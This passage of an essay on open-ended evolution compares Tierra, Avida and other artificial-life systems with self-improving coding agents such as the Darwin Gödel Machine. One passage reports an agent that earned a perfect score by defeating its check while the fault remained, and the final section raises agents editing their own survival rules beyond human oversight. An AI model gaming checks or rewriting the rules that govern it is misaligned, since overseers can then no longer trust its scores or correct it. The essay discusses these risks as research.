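This doesn't undermine either reply as a claim about what has happened on Earth, because a lucky planet is still a real example. But most planets with life might have nothing more complex than bacteria after four billion years, and so would have no observers.

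The bias is strongest for innovations that observers need, such as complex cells, large bodies and brains. Problem-solving in octopuses and crows is better evidence, because those lineages did not lead to humans and human existence did not depend on them. But both share with humans a descent from the first eukaryotic cells and the first animals, so they aren't evidence of how likely those earlier steps were. The bias matters much less for orchids, bats and bacteria that eat plastic, since people could have existed without them.

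## Self-replicating programs and how long their novelty lasts

Researchers can rerun an artificial world as often as they like, which they can't do with the history of life. Since about 1990 they have filled such worlds with programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory. Roughly the same rule applies to these programs as to organisms: those that make copies leave descendants, and the rest disappear. If the requirement to reproduce were enough on its own to produce endless novelty, it should do so in these worlds.

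### How programs copy themselves in Tierra

The best-known world of self-replicating programs is Tierra, by the ecologist Thomas Ray. In most evolutionary software, a central program copies the candidates, so someone has to tell it which ones to copy. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argues that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because the organisms can't "invent their own fitness functions". When programs copy themselves, selection favours anything that helps them make more copies, including tricks the programmer never thought of.

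Tierra's world is a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which he had written to do nothing but copy itself:

1. The program searches memory for two short markers, one at its own beginning and one at its end, and subtracts their positions to get its length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying procedure, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
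4. It splits off the copy, which starts running as a separate program, and returns to step 2.

Each copy takes a little over 800 steps to make. The programs take turns on the processor, and after about 400,000 steps some 375 of them fill 80% of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper deletes programs to make room. It generally deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. The system also flips bits at random. At Ray's usual settings, between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's offspring contain a copying error.

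Nobody scores these programs, but processor time and memory are scarce, so here too they compete to reproduce. Ray expected selection to favour programs that needed less processor time per copy, and it did. He also chose the formula that allots processor time according to a program's length. One setting favours short programs, another favours long ones, and a third is neutral. The first two come close to a hidden objective, because they reward being short or long regardless of what the program does. In one run that favoured long programs, the programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

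### The first parasites

Tierra became famous for its parasites, which can arise from a single-bit change. The ancestor's copying procedure starts with the marker 1100, and the program ends with the marker 1110. A mutation in the third digit of the first marker makes the two identical. The mutated program then finds an "end" marker in the middle of its code, calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copies only those 45, so its offspring lack the copying procedure.

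These offspring can't reproduce on their own. But Tierra lets programs read and run one another's code, though not write over it. When one of these short programs searches for a copying procedure, it finds a neighbour's and uses it to copy itself, which makes it a parasite and the neighbour its host. The parasite has little more than half as many instructions to copy as its host, so it multiplies faster. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying procedure to use one, and their numbers fall until the hosts recover. A parasite's fitness depends on how common hosts are, so no single fitness ranking covers both parasites and hosts.

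Ray found a whole series of further types, some of which evolved in response to earlier ones.

| Type | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the first parasites cannot persist around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Gets round that resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and makes parasites copy it too |
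| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when it is next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes over the signals they pass |

When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the parasite's record of its position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the processor copies the hyper-parasite, which drives the parasites extinct. The surviving programs are so alike that they can come to depend on one another, and cheats can then exploit that dependence.

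Ray also tested how parasites affect diversity. He switched off mutation and started a world with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million steps, only eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one type of parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite. This is only one comparison, and it concerns the survival of existing types, but it suggests that an extra kind of interaction can slow a single type's takeover of the population.

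### How Tierra's novelty ran out

Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion steps and favoured neither short nor long programs. Little seemed to change for long periods, with programs of about 80 instructions dominating for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. One run produced 1,180 different lengths of program. Ray concluded that his programs showed open-ended evolution and that creating life seemed rather easy.

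Taylor (2014), citing Ray's own later work in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reports that in each run the only new variants were eventually ones that made no difference to reproduction. The runs still produced distinct programs, but no new ways of surviving and reproducing.

In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor also questions how inventive the early stages were. The parasites appeared because Ray's design made them very easy to find. Changing one bit of the ancestor could produce a parasite, and the rules already let programs run their neighbours' code. Taylor suspects that systems like Tierra can produce only "more-of-the-same" innovations, such as more efficient code. This seems to understate the novelty of the hyper-parasites a little. The one Ray describes differs from the ancestor by 19 instructions, and he had designed the ancestor only to copy itself. But the hyper-parasite still relies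 on being able to run other programs' code.

### Avida and its rewards

In 1993 Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Chris Adami developed Avida, inspired by Tierra. Its programs also copy themselves, but they can earn extra processor time by solving problems the researchers choose. In 2003 Richard Lenski, who had started the long-running experiment with bacteria, worked with Ofria, Adami and the philosopher Robert Pennock, using Avida to study how complicated abilities evolve.

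The problems were nine logic functions, each of which turns one or two strings of 0s and 1s into a new string. The hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Given 1100 and 1010, it outputs 1001. Avida's language has only one built-in logic operation, so a program has to build everything else from that. Computing EQU takes at least five uses of that operation, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

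Performing each function multiplied a program's processor time by a set factor, from 2 for the two easiest to 32 for EQU. A program that performed all nine therefore ran about 34 million times as fast as it would have without the rewards. A program earned each reward only once, and the ancestor could perform none of the functions.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, compared three kinds of environment:

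| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No single simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved at least once no matter which one or two went unrewarded. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. But when none of the simpler functions were rewarded, EQU never evolved, even though those populations produced more variants, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million.

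In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps. The program needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform it, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before had disabled one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. The lineage therefore reached the new ability through a temporary loss, much as a robot has to move away from the exit to leave a dead end. Only two programs ever had the damaged code, so it could easily have died out before EQU appeared.

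Avida's rewards are an explicit objective, added to the competition to reproduce, and they worked because they covered intermediate steps. Taylor objects that the researchers supplied the drive towards complexity themselves by setting nine progressively harder tasks. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they had set up the experiment to succeed, and reply that evolutionary theory says complex features need useful intermediates. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but it doesn't explain where a constant supply of useful intermediates would come from. In Avida the supply is limited to the tasks in the reward table, so a program that performs all nine can improve only by copying itself more efficiently, unless someone adds a tenth.

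### Geb and the activity test

Geb, a program by Alastair Channon, has no such table. Its agents live on a grid, where they can move, turn, fight and mate. Each has a neural network that grows according to its genes. There is no food and no task, so an agent's success depends on how it deals with the others. In 2001 Channon reported that Geb had passed the test based on activity statistics, which track how long components persist. It was the first program of its kind to be classed as unbounded, as the fossil record had been.

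Two years earlier, Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* had described a series of toy models, the last of which also showed unbounded activity. Maley called their success "underwhelming" and inferred that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure. This criticizes the test but doesn't show that Geb is as trivial as the toy models. Still, if a toy model can pass, passing the test isn't by itself strong evidence of the kind of novelty that both replies depend on.

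Packard and colleagues report that when Channon later enlarged Geb's world and raised the limit on neurons together, the maximum complexity of its agents grew only in proportion to the logarithm of those limits. If this relationship were exact, doubling the complexity reached in a world 100 squares long would take a world 10,000 squares long, and doubling it again would take one 100 million squares long. Such growth has no ceiling in principle, but in practice it soon requires a great deal of computation.

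In the 2015 paper on requirements for open-ended evolution, Taylor lists Geb among systems that focus on processing information. Geb's agents can evolve cleverer ways to decide when to fight or turn, but their set of possible actions is fixed, which rules out most of the changes that Taylor calls creative.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida started with an ancestor that could already copy itself, and Geb has reproduction built in as an action. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024) used neither in *Computational Life*. In their main experiment, they filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible values of a byte were instructions, so a typical string contained two or three instructions, and the rest was meaningless data.

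The computer then repeatedly took two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program and separated the halves. While running, the program could overwrite any part of itself, so code from one string could change the other. There was no score or reaper, and the only built-in means of copying was a pair of instructions that each moved a single byte.

In about 40% of runs, a string that copied itself over its partner appeared within 16,000 rounds, and its descendants soon took over the memory. This also happened without random mutations, because the strings kept altering one another. Selection therefore began even though no one had made reproduction a goal. Strings that overwrote others with copies of themselves became common because copying increased their number, which fits the first reply's claim that evolution needs no target.

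Whether replicators arose still depended on the programming language. They appeared in several others, but not in a very simple one with a single instruction, even though the researchers could write a replicator in it by hand. Once replicators have filled the memory, they compete for space, as Tierra's programs do. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that more complex behaviour continued to emerge after the first takeover, but their main result concerns how replication begins, and they don't show that new kinds of replicator would keep appearing.

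### Genesis and its hidden preferences

In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tried to measure directly what happens when evolution has no fitness score. A population of 512 agents evolves with limited resources and a penalty for long genomes. Sharma ran it 12 times for 10,000 generations, gradually removing the external fitness score. The results need independent confirmation, because this is a short, single-author paper, published in the companion proceedings of a conference in July 2026.

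Evolution counted as "sustained" if, typically, at least a tenth of genetic changes lasted more than 500 generations. Seven of the 12 runs met this standard, which Sharma reports was significantly better than four other methods, including novelty search. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 82%. Sharma measured complexity by how far a computer could compress a description of the agents' expressed traits, since a repetitive description compresses well. In every successful run, the population kept changing, but its complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on this scale.

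Sharma then let agents modify their environment by releasing a long-lasting chemical. In a control group, agents incurred the same penalty for releasing it, but no chemical appeared. After ten runs of 50,000 generations in each group, the measure of trait complexity was zero in both, and the agents' sequences of actions were equally complex. The chemical built up, but the agents evolved no response to it. This is weak evidence against environmental change as a source of novelty, because a measure that is zero in both groups can't show which did better. Oxygen would also have created few niches if no cell had evolved a use for it. In a third experiment, Sharma protected new types from immediate competition, and the two groups began to differ, but this experiment covered only two starting points and 500 generations.

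Genesis is also a doubtful example of search without an objective. It selects survivors by energy efficiency, resource acquisition and stability of interactions. An agent that does better on one of these and no worse on the others ranks higher. The ranking is only partial, since it can't order an efficient agent against a stable one, but Sharma chose all three criteria, and more of each is always better. Genesis also keeps an archive of unusual genomes and puts some back into the population when novelty runs low. Removing either this archive or the mechanism that adjusts how harsh the limits are raised the failure rate from 42% to more than 90%. The activity that continued after the fitness score was removed therefore depended on a built-in preference for novelty.

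The penalty on long genomes may also contribute to the plateau. Its length-dependent part grows as the length to the power of 1.5, so doubling a genome multiplies that part by about 2.8. Added complexity would then have to bring steadily larger benefits to outweigh the penalty. Sharma suspects that the world's fixed physics more generally is a cause, and plans to let the physical laws evolve.

### Why the programs stall

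Small populations are one possible explanation. Tierra's ancestor filled its memory with about 375 copies, and Taylor puts the largest Avida populations at around 12,000. By the earlier formula for genetic drift, a mutation that raises fitness by a tenth of a percent in a population of 375 is about 1.4 times as likely to take over as one that has no effect on fitness. In a population of a million, it would be about 2,000 times as likely. Many small improvements must have disappeared from these worlds by chance.

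Yet size can't be the whole explanation. Each of Lenski's flasks holds hundreds of millions of bacteria at the end of each day, but most of their evolution made them better at growing on glucose. Geb's agents gained only slowly from a larger world.

The physics of these worlds is also very simple. Taylor points out that programs in Tierra and Avida don't have to gather material to make their offspring. No program needs to eat another, and none leaves waste that others could live on. In one of Lenski's flasks, by contrast, a new type of bacterium evolved to live on the waste of another type. Programs in Tierra also can't evolve a new kind of body, because the system gives each newborn a standard virtual processor. Programs could run several processes at once only after the designers added that capacity.

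Karl Sims's virtual creatures, from 1994, show what evolution can produce in a world with richer physics. They had jointed bodies and moved through simulated water or over land, and some competed for possession of a cube. Taylor considers the results of these contests among the most impressive in virtual evolution. But Sims scored his creatures on what they did, so he had an explicit objective. His creatures suggest that evolution with an objective in a well-made world can produce more inventive results than evolution without one in a poorly made world.

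A third explanation is that programs have too few ways to affect one another. Tierra's programs can find, read and run other programs' code, and nearly all of Tierra's famous innovations exploit this. Once parasites, resistance and a few countermeasures have evolved, there may be little left to discover. Taylor's 2015 paper attributes part of the problem to the rule that stops programs from overwriting one another, because it isolates them. But in the game Core War, an earlier system without that rule, programs could destroy one another too easily for evolution to last long. *Computational Life* shows that replicators can take over even where overwriting is allowed, so the rule may not be necessary in every language.

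The runs may also have been too short. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues evolved ten Avida populations for 200,000 generations, with rewards for 77 logic tasks. In all ten, a curve with a ceiling fitted the rise in fitness much better than a power law. They then continued each population ten times for another 200,000 generations, and 17 of the 100 continuations exceeded the predicted ceiling. In the most extreme case, fitness ended at about 24 million times the predicted ceiling, which is possible because the rewards multiply.

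Wiser and colleagues also argue that most of the predicted ceilings could not have been real. All ten populations descended from the same ancestor by small steps, each of which produced a program that could reproduce. In principle, any population could retrace its steps to the ancestor and then follow the path of the most successful one, so none could have a true ceiling lower than the fitness another had already reached. That route might be extremely unlikely, though, and 83 of the 100 continuations stayed below their predicted ceilings. They also measured fitness on a fixed list of tasks, so longer runs might bring more points without bringing any new way of life.

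These four explanations are compatible, and hardly anyone has tested them against one another in the same system. The limit on interactions is probably the most basic, because more time and space help only while there is something left to find. Ray's comparison with and without parasites also suggests this, though it measured how many types survived, not how many new ones arose.

### Whether removing the objective is enough

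Tierra has no explicit objective, and its novelty still ran out, so leaving out the fitness function is not enough to make a search open-ended. This counts against a common use of the first reply, which treats the missing objective as the reason for nature's creativity. It doesn't refute the reply itself, which claims only that a search without an objective can produce unbounded novelty. Roughly the same rule of reproduction has produced new ways of life for billions of years on Earth but only a handful in Tierra, so the rule can't explain the difference. The second reply has the same problem if it credits life's inventions to reproduction as an objective.

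Either a hidden objective or a constraint could explain why Tierra stalled. A critic could argue, with some justification, that the hidden objective was fast copying. Once the hyper-parasites have eliminated the parasites, the remaining programs compete for the same processor time and memory, which comes close to ranking them all by copying speed. But if the instruction set allows only a few ways for programs to exploit one another, evolution will use them up and stall whether or not anything ranks the programs.

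An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could wait until a world like Tierra stalled, then add new ways for programs to interact without changing the competition for processor time and memory. If new ways of life appeared, the race to copy faster could not have been holding them back. If they then stopped appearing, the supply of interactions would be the likelier limit, and the researchers would have to find out how programs could create new interactions themselves.

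## How far the argument carries to self-improving AI systems

Programs in Tierra and Avida change through random errors, while programs in a newer family of systems use a language model to rewrite their own code on purpose. Designers of the newer systems take natural evolution as a model, so it matters to them whether evolution's record applies to these systems.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. In practice, almost no useful change can be proved to help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test, in which the program makes the change and the researchers' software checks the result.

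### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The programs in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents, which write and repair software. Each consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout, and ordinary code that determines what the model sees, which tools it has and how many attempts it makes. That code is software too, so the agent can work on it like any other. The search runs as follows:

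1. An archive of agents starts with a single simple one. It can run commands, and it can view or overwrite whole files but not parts of them.
2. The system draws parents from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes this into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
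4. The child attempts tasks from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It starts with ten and goes on to more if it can do the basic work.
5. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent, and the system never removes an agent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

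where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth gets 0.047, so it is about a tenth as likely to be drawn. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are about level. An agent that solves every task cannot be a parent at all.

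Admission to the archive is a minimal criterion, like the exam that admits everyone with half marks. But a run produces only 80 children, and the benchmark score strongly influences which archive members become their parents. Members that have passed must therefore again compete for a scarce resource, with the score as an explicit objective. Taking into account how many offspring each member already has reduces this influence but does not remove it.

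Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a language model from 2024. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired tools for viewing and editing parts of files, and had begun to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

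The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The scores below come from the smaller sets of tasks they used during the search, on which the first agent scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
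| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to help for the reason Lehman and Stanley gave for their maze results. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have dropped them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results, but a run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as a run without self-improvement or without the archive. Luck and the higher spending may each explain some of the difference in performance.

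The improvements also carried over unevenly to other language models. When a newer model replaced the original, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the first agent 19.0%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent beat the first one by just over one percentage point with each of two other models.

### What later systems allow to change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers fixed the language model, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents and the procedure for proposing improvements. Three systems from 2026 allow some of these to change.

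The fixed procedure for proposing improvements works best when the agent's task resembles rewriting its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that getting better at coding may help an agent rewrite itself, but getting better at poetry probably won't. Each of their agents is one editable program with two parts, one that does the task and another that rewrites both the first part and itself.

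The researchers also tested the system on two tasks other than coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the scoring rules for training a simulated four-legged robot. Median accuracy at predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 0.71, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. The starting score exaggerates the gain, because the first agent answered in the wrong format and got no credit. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the new tasks by hand reached 0.59, and the difference between that and 0.71 could be chance.

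Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents in general. They moved the evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and held the rewriting part fixed. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.63 within 50 rounds, but stayed at 0 with the original rewriting part. Moving only the evolved rewriting part gave nearly the whole gain, so the agents had learned something about how to improve that wasn't specific to papers or robots. But when both kinds of agent could keep rewriting everything for 200 rounds, those that started from scratch reached 0.61 and those that started from evolved programs reached 0.64, no clear difference. The evolved procedure made improvement faster, but there is no good evidence that it raised the accuracy the agents could eventually reach.

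*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes self-improving AI systems as "fully open-ended", but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded improvement. They kept the tasks, tests, language models and rule for choosing parents fixed in their main experiments.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, made the judges evolve too. Some jobs, such as writing a research paper, have no answer key. But there are records of which papers human reviewers accepted, so a system can test a reviewer even when it can't test a writer. The search alternates between two stages:

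1. For a period called an epoch, one AI reviewer stays fixed and judges the work of every writer. New reviewers evolve at the same time, and the system tests them on a fixed set of papers with known human decisions.
2. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer that does best on this fixed set takes over. The system discards the scores that depended on the old reviewer, since the new one might have judged differently.

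The standard for writers changes, but reviewers are always judged by their accuracy on the same fixed set. Apart from estimation errors, that accuracy can only go up. If each estimate is within two percentage points of the truth, a new reviewer can be at most four points worse than the one it replaces. The reviewers therefore have an objective in the strict sense, even though the writers they judge have no single ranking across epochs.

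Iacob and colleagues loosened this arrangement in one experiment because AI reviewers tend to favour AI writing. The reviewer that evolved under a fixed standard accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. So after each replacement, they also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

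With about the same amount of computing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the resulting writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer. But the reviewers hardly agreed about the new writer's papers, with one accepting 2% and another 81%. No humans reviewed the papers, so the writers may have become better at research or merely better at getting papers past AI reviewers.

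In Population-Centered Evolution, which Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *The View from Nowhere*, a language model compares the records of a whole population of agents before it proposes a change to one of them. The method uses the whole population because its agents often solve more tasks between them than any one agent does alone. In one run of an earlier system, the agents together solved 9 more of 60 tasks than the best of them did. On one task, 10 of 17 attempts had ended without submitting any change to the code, and the comparison led to an agent that checks for an empty answer before it stops.

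Each run lasted ten generations, with two children per generation. The best agent solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 96.7% of Polyglot, up from 52.0% and 65.1% for the starting agent. That 52.0% is slightly above the 50.0% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 rounds on 200 tasks from the same benchmark. The starting agent differed from the Darwin Gödel Machine's mainly in using a newer language model, which none of these searches can alter.

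### How the systems compare with nature

| | Natural evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Population-Centered Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, and through them bodies and behaviour | The agent's code | The agent's code, including the part that rewrites it | The code of agents and of their judges | The agent's code, in permitted files |
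| What offspring inherit | Mainly genes | The parent's code | The parent's code and the improvement methods in it | The parent's code for all its roles | The parent's code, altered in the light of the whole population's records |
| What decides who leaves descendants | Reproduction among rivals | Benchmark score and number of offspring | Task score and number of offspring | The success of an agent and its descendants, partly as evolved judges see it | Benchmark score and novelty |
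| Who makes the environment | Physical processes and the organisms themselves | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers, and in part the evolved judges | The researchers |
| Size of the search | Around 10³⁰ microbes alive now, after four billion years | 80 children | 80 to 200 rounds | About 21 agents a run in its robot experiment | 20 children, or 40 in a longer run |

In all four systems the archive keeps agents that would have died out in nature, so "survival" means little more than a chance of being a parent. Inheritance differs just as much. A mouse can't pass on what it learned about owls through its genes, but some hyperagents evolved a memory in which they stored conclusions for later versions. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that version 55 had judged papers too harshly and version 64 more evenly, and proposed combining the two.

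### Scores that stand in for something else

Reproduction keeps a lineage in existence. A bacterium that doesn't divide leaves no descendants, and no one has to check for this to happen. A lineage also can't survive by faking reproduction. Parasites and cheats still have to reproduce, even though they do so at the expense of others.

A benchmark score is a proxy for something people want, such as programming skill, and the score can rise without any improvement in that skill. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their system to fix a known fault in its agents, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check while the fault remained. Evolution has no equivalent of this failure, because reproduction is not a proxy for some further goal.

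Benchmarks can also be wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had introduced in 2024. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

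These flaws affect the evolutionary results differently. A faulty test steers the search away from agents that solve the problem correctly. Memorized answers matter less for comparisons within one system, because the language model is the same from start to end. They can't easily explain a rise from 20% to 50%, but they do make 50% a poor guide to how the agent would do on unpublished problems.

Chance is a further problem. In nature, many individuals of a type are tested over many generations, so luck tends to average out. These searches often test an agent only once. The Polyglot agent that Yan and colleagues selected from their main run had solved all 60 of its search tasks, but it averaged 96% when they tested it five more times on the same tasks, so the perfect score was partly luck.

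In one respect, the Darwin Gödel Machine works like natural reproduction, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce a child, whatever its benchmark score. Only about half of the children in the SWE-bench run met this requirement. If the system chose parents at random from those that did, it would be a search with a real minimal criterion, but there would be little selection for skill at repairing other people's software.

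### Who sets the tasks

Organisms change what it takes to reproduce, as cyanobacteria did when they added oxygen to the air. A coding agent's score on a fixed benchmark, however, doesn't depend on which other agents are in the archive, so a single ranking always applies. Metz and colleagues showed that for organisms such a ranking exists only in special cases. Agents affect one another mainly by competing to be parents or by leaving records that a model can read later, not by eating each other's waste or hiding from each other as organisms do.

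A fixed set of tasks also stops measuring improvement once an agent solves them all. Yan and colleagues extended one Polyglot run to twenty generations. An agent solved all 60 tasks in generation 2, counting from 0, so the remaining 17 generations could not improve on that score. Several later agents matched it, and some may have been better programmers than the first, but the search had no measure that could distinguish them.

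A designer can delay this point by changing the tasks. Iacob and colleagues tried this with the simulated robot. Agents wrote scoring rules for teaching it to walk, and in later epochs the researchers placed a larger and larger obstacle in its path. They then asked the agents for a rule that would teach it to jump, which the agents had not practised. All five runs with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it, and the average score was 19% higher. Five runs per condition are too few to rule out luck. The researchers also chose the obstacle and when to enlarge it, so the agents had not created their own challenge.

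The evolving reviewers come closer to nature, because what counts as a good paper depends on which reviewer has evolved. Writers and reviewers resemble the virus and the bacteria that kept changing each other's conditions. Unlike the bacteria, though, the reviewers have to agree with a fixed set of human decisions.

Removing the answer key would make the system more like nature, but perhaps not more useful. Iacob and colleagues kept it partly because systems that reward themselves can drift. Writers and reviewers might come to share a preference for something worthless. The peacock's tail may be a natural example. Fisher suggested that once many peahens prefer long tails, a peahen who shares the preference tends to have long-tailed sons, which other peahens will prefer in turn. Tail length and the preference for it can then increase together, even if longer tails make it harder to escape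 from tigers.

### Novelty that people can use

A peacock's tail counts as a success in evolution as long as peacocks reproduce. What evolution produces doesn't have to be useful to people, and it has produced tapeworms and malaria. Someone who spends $22,000 on evolving a coding agent wants better software and would be disappointed to get a new kind of digital parasite instead.

Engineers therefore need some test of usefulness, and the systems described here all have one. The critic is right that these systems have an objective, but it is not hidden, since the researchers publish the scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their system is not truly open-ended because it ties improvement to a single objective. They suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

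A minimal criterion would leave more room for surprises. The system could require agents to be good enough at coding and then let them vary in every other way. But most variations would do nothing useful, and a run with 80 children can try far fewer of them than a planet of bacteria can. More compute would make this approach more attractive, as would a way to recognise unexpected discoveries with little computation.

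The inventions so far are useful but mostly familiar. Programmers had already given other coding agents tools for replacing part of a file, and asking a model to choose among several attempts was a common technique. Finding these features automatically is good evidence that such a search can improve agents, but only weak evidence that it can keep producing new kinds of agent. The memory and record-keeping that evolved in hyperagents are better candidates for something new because they changed how later improvements came about, although software engineers have long kept notes and performance logs too.

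### What a designer can add

Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine, made a case for learning from evolution in his 2019 paper *AI-GAs*, short for AI-generating algorithms. These algorithms would produce general artificial intelligence largely by themselves, searching for the AI's structure, its way of learning and the environments in which it learns. Clune cites evolution on Earth as evidence that a simple process can produce intelligence, though observers would exist only on planets where evolution had succeeded. Because repeating the whole process would take far too much computing, he looks for shortcuts.

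Language models provide a shortcut that was not available when Clune's paper was written. Hughes and colleagues argue that models trained on human writing can guide an open-ended search because they contain much information about what people find interesting or useful. A model can also suggest changes that are much more likely to work than random ones. Each Avida population produced millions of variants, and many populations still never evolved the hardest logic function, whereas Yan and colleagues improved a working software engineer's assistant with 20 variants.

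That comparison makes the newer system look better than it should, because much of the search had taken place before the run began. The model had learned from code that programmers had spent decades inventing, testing and discarding. This prior knowledge is an advantage over evolution, and engineers have no reason to refuse it. But a quick success may reflect what the model already knew rather than how inventive the search was.

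Designers can also use hindsight to choose which agents become parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of its whole branch of the family tree. It and the Red Queen Gödel Machine both add up the tasks that an agent and all its descendants have solved and divide by the number they have attempted. An agent with a poor score of its own can therefore become a parent again if its descendants have done well. Natural selection can't go back to an earlier ancestor in this way, even when a change blocks later improvements, as the mobile DNA in Lenski's population Ara+1 seems to have done.

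A drawback of directed variation is that a model tends to suggest what already looks sensible. Yan and colleagues tested this by giving a model the same failed task five times and asking for an improvement each time. For one task, all five proposals changed the agent's written instructions. Adding more examples of successes and failures made no difference. When the model also received a comparison of the whole population, two of the five proposals changed how the agent ran instead. For another task, all five proposals were of the same kind even with the comparison. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a model's proposals can be much less varied than random mutations, most of which would be useless.

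The difference between a model's goal-directed proposals and random mutation matters most for inventions whose value appears late. A model asked to make dinosaurs fly might never have suggested the first feathers. An archive helps preserve such features, but only after something produces them, and mutation can produce them because it occurs regardless of their eventual use.

The argument therefore applies most strongly to self-improving AI systems when people already know roughly what a good result looks like. In those cases, knowledge and hindsight can make up for a small search, and the experiments show large gains. The evidence for novelty that nobody would have thought to ask for comes from natural evolution, an enormous search in a world full of other evolving organisms. No experiment has yet shown that a language model's knowledge can replace either the scale of that search or the other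 organisms. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether their system would keep improving if it ran for longer.

### Who sets the terms of survival

If a fixed set of tasks limits novelty, one remedy is to let the agents change the tasks, the judges and the rules for choosing parents. The safety objection is that people would then lose control of what the agents become. Selection keeps whatever helps a lineage persist, which is how it produces parasites in nature and cancers within a single body. An agent that could edit the rules that determine whether it survives might persist by making them easier to satisfy.

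The researchers who build these systems take the objection seriously. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make unsafe behaviour worse from one generation to the next. They also warn that the code could become too complicated for people to understand. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that such systems may start to change faster than anyone can check them.

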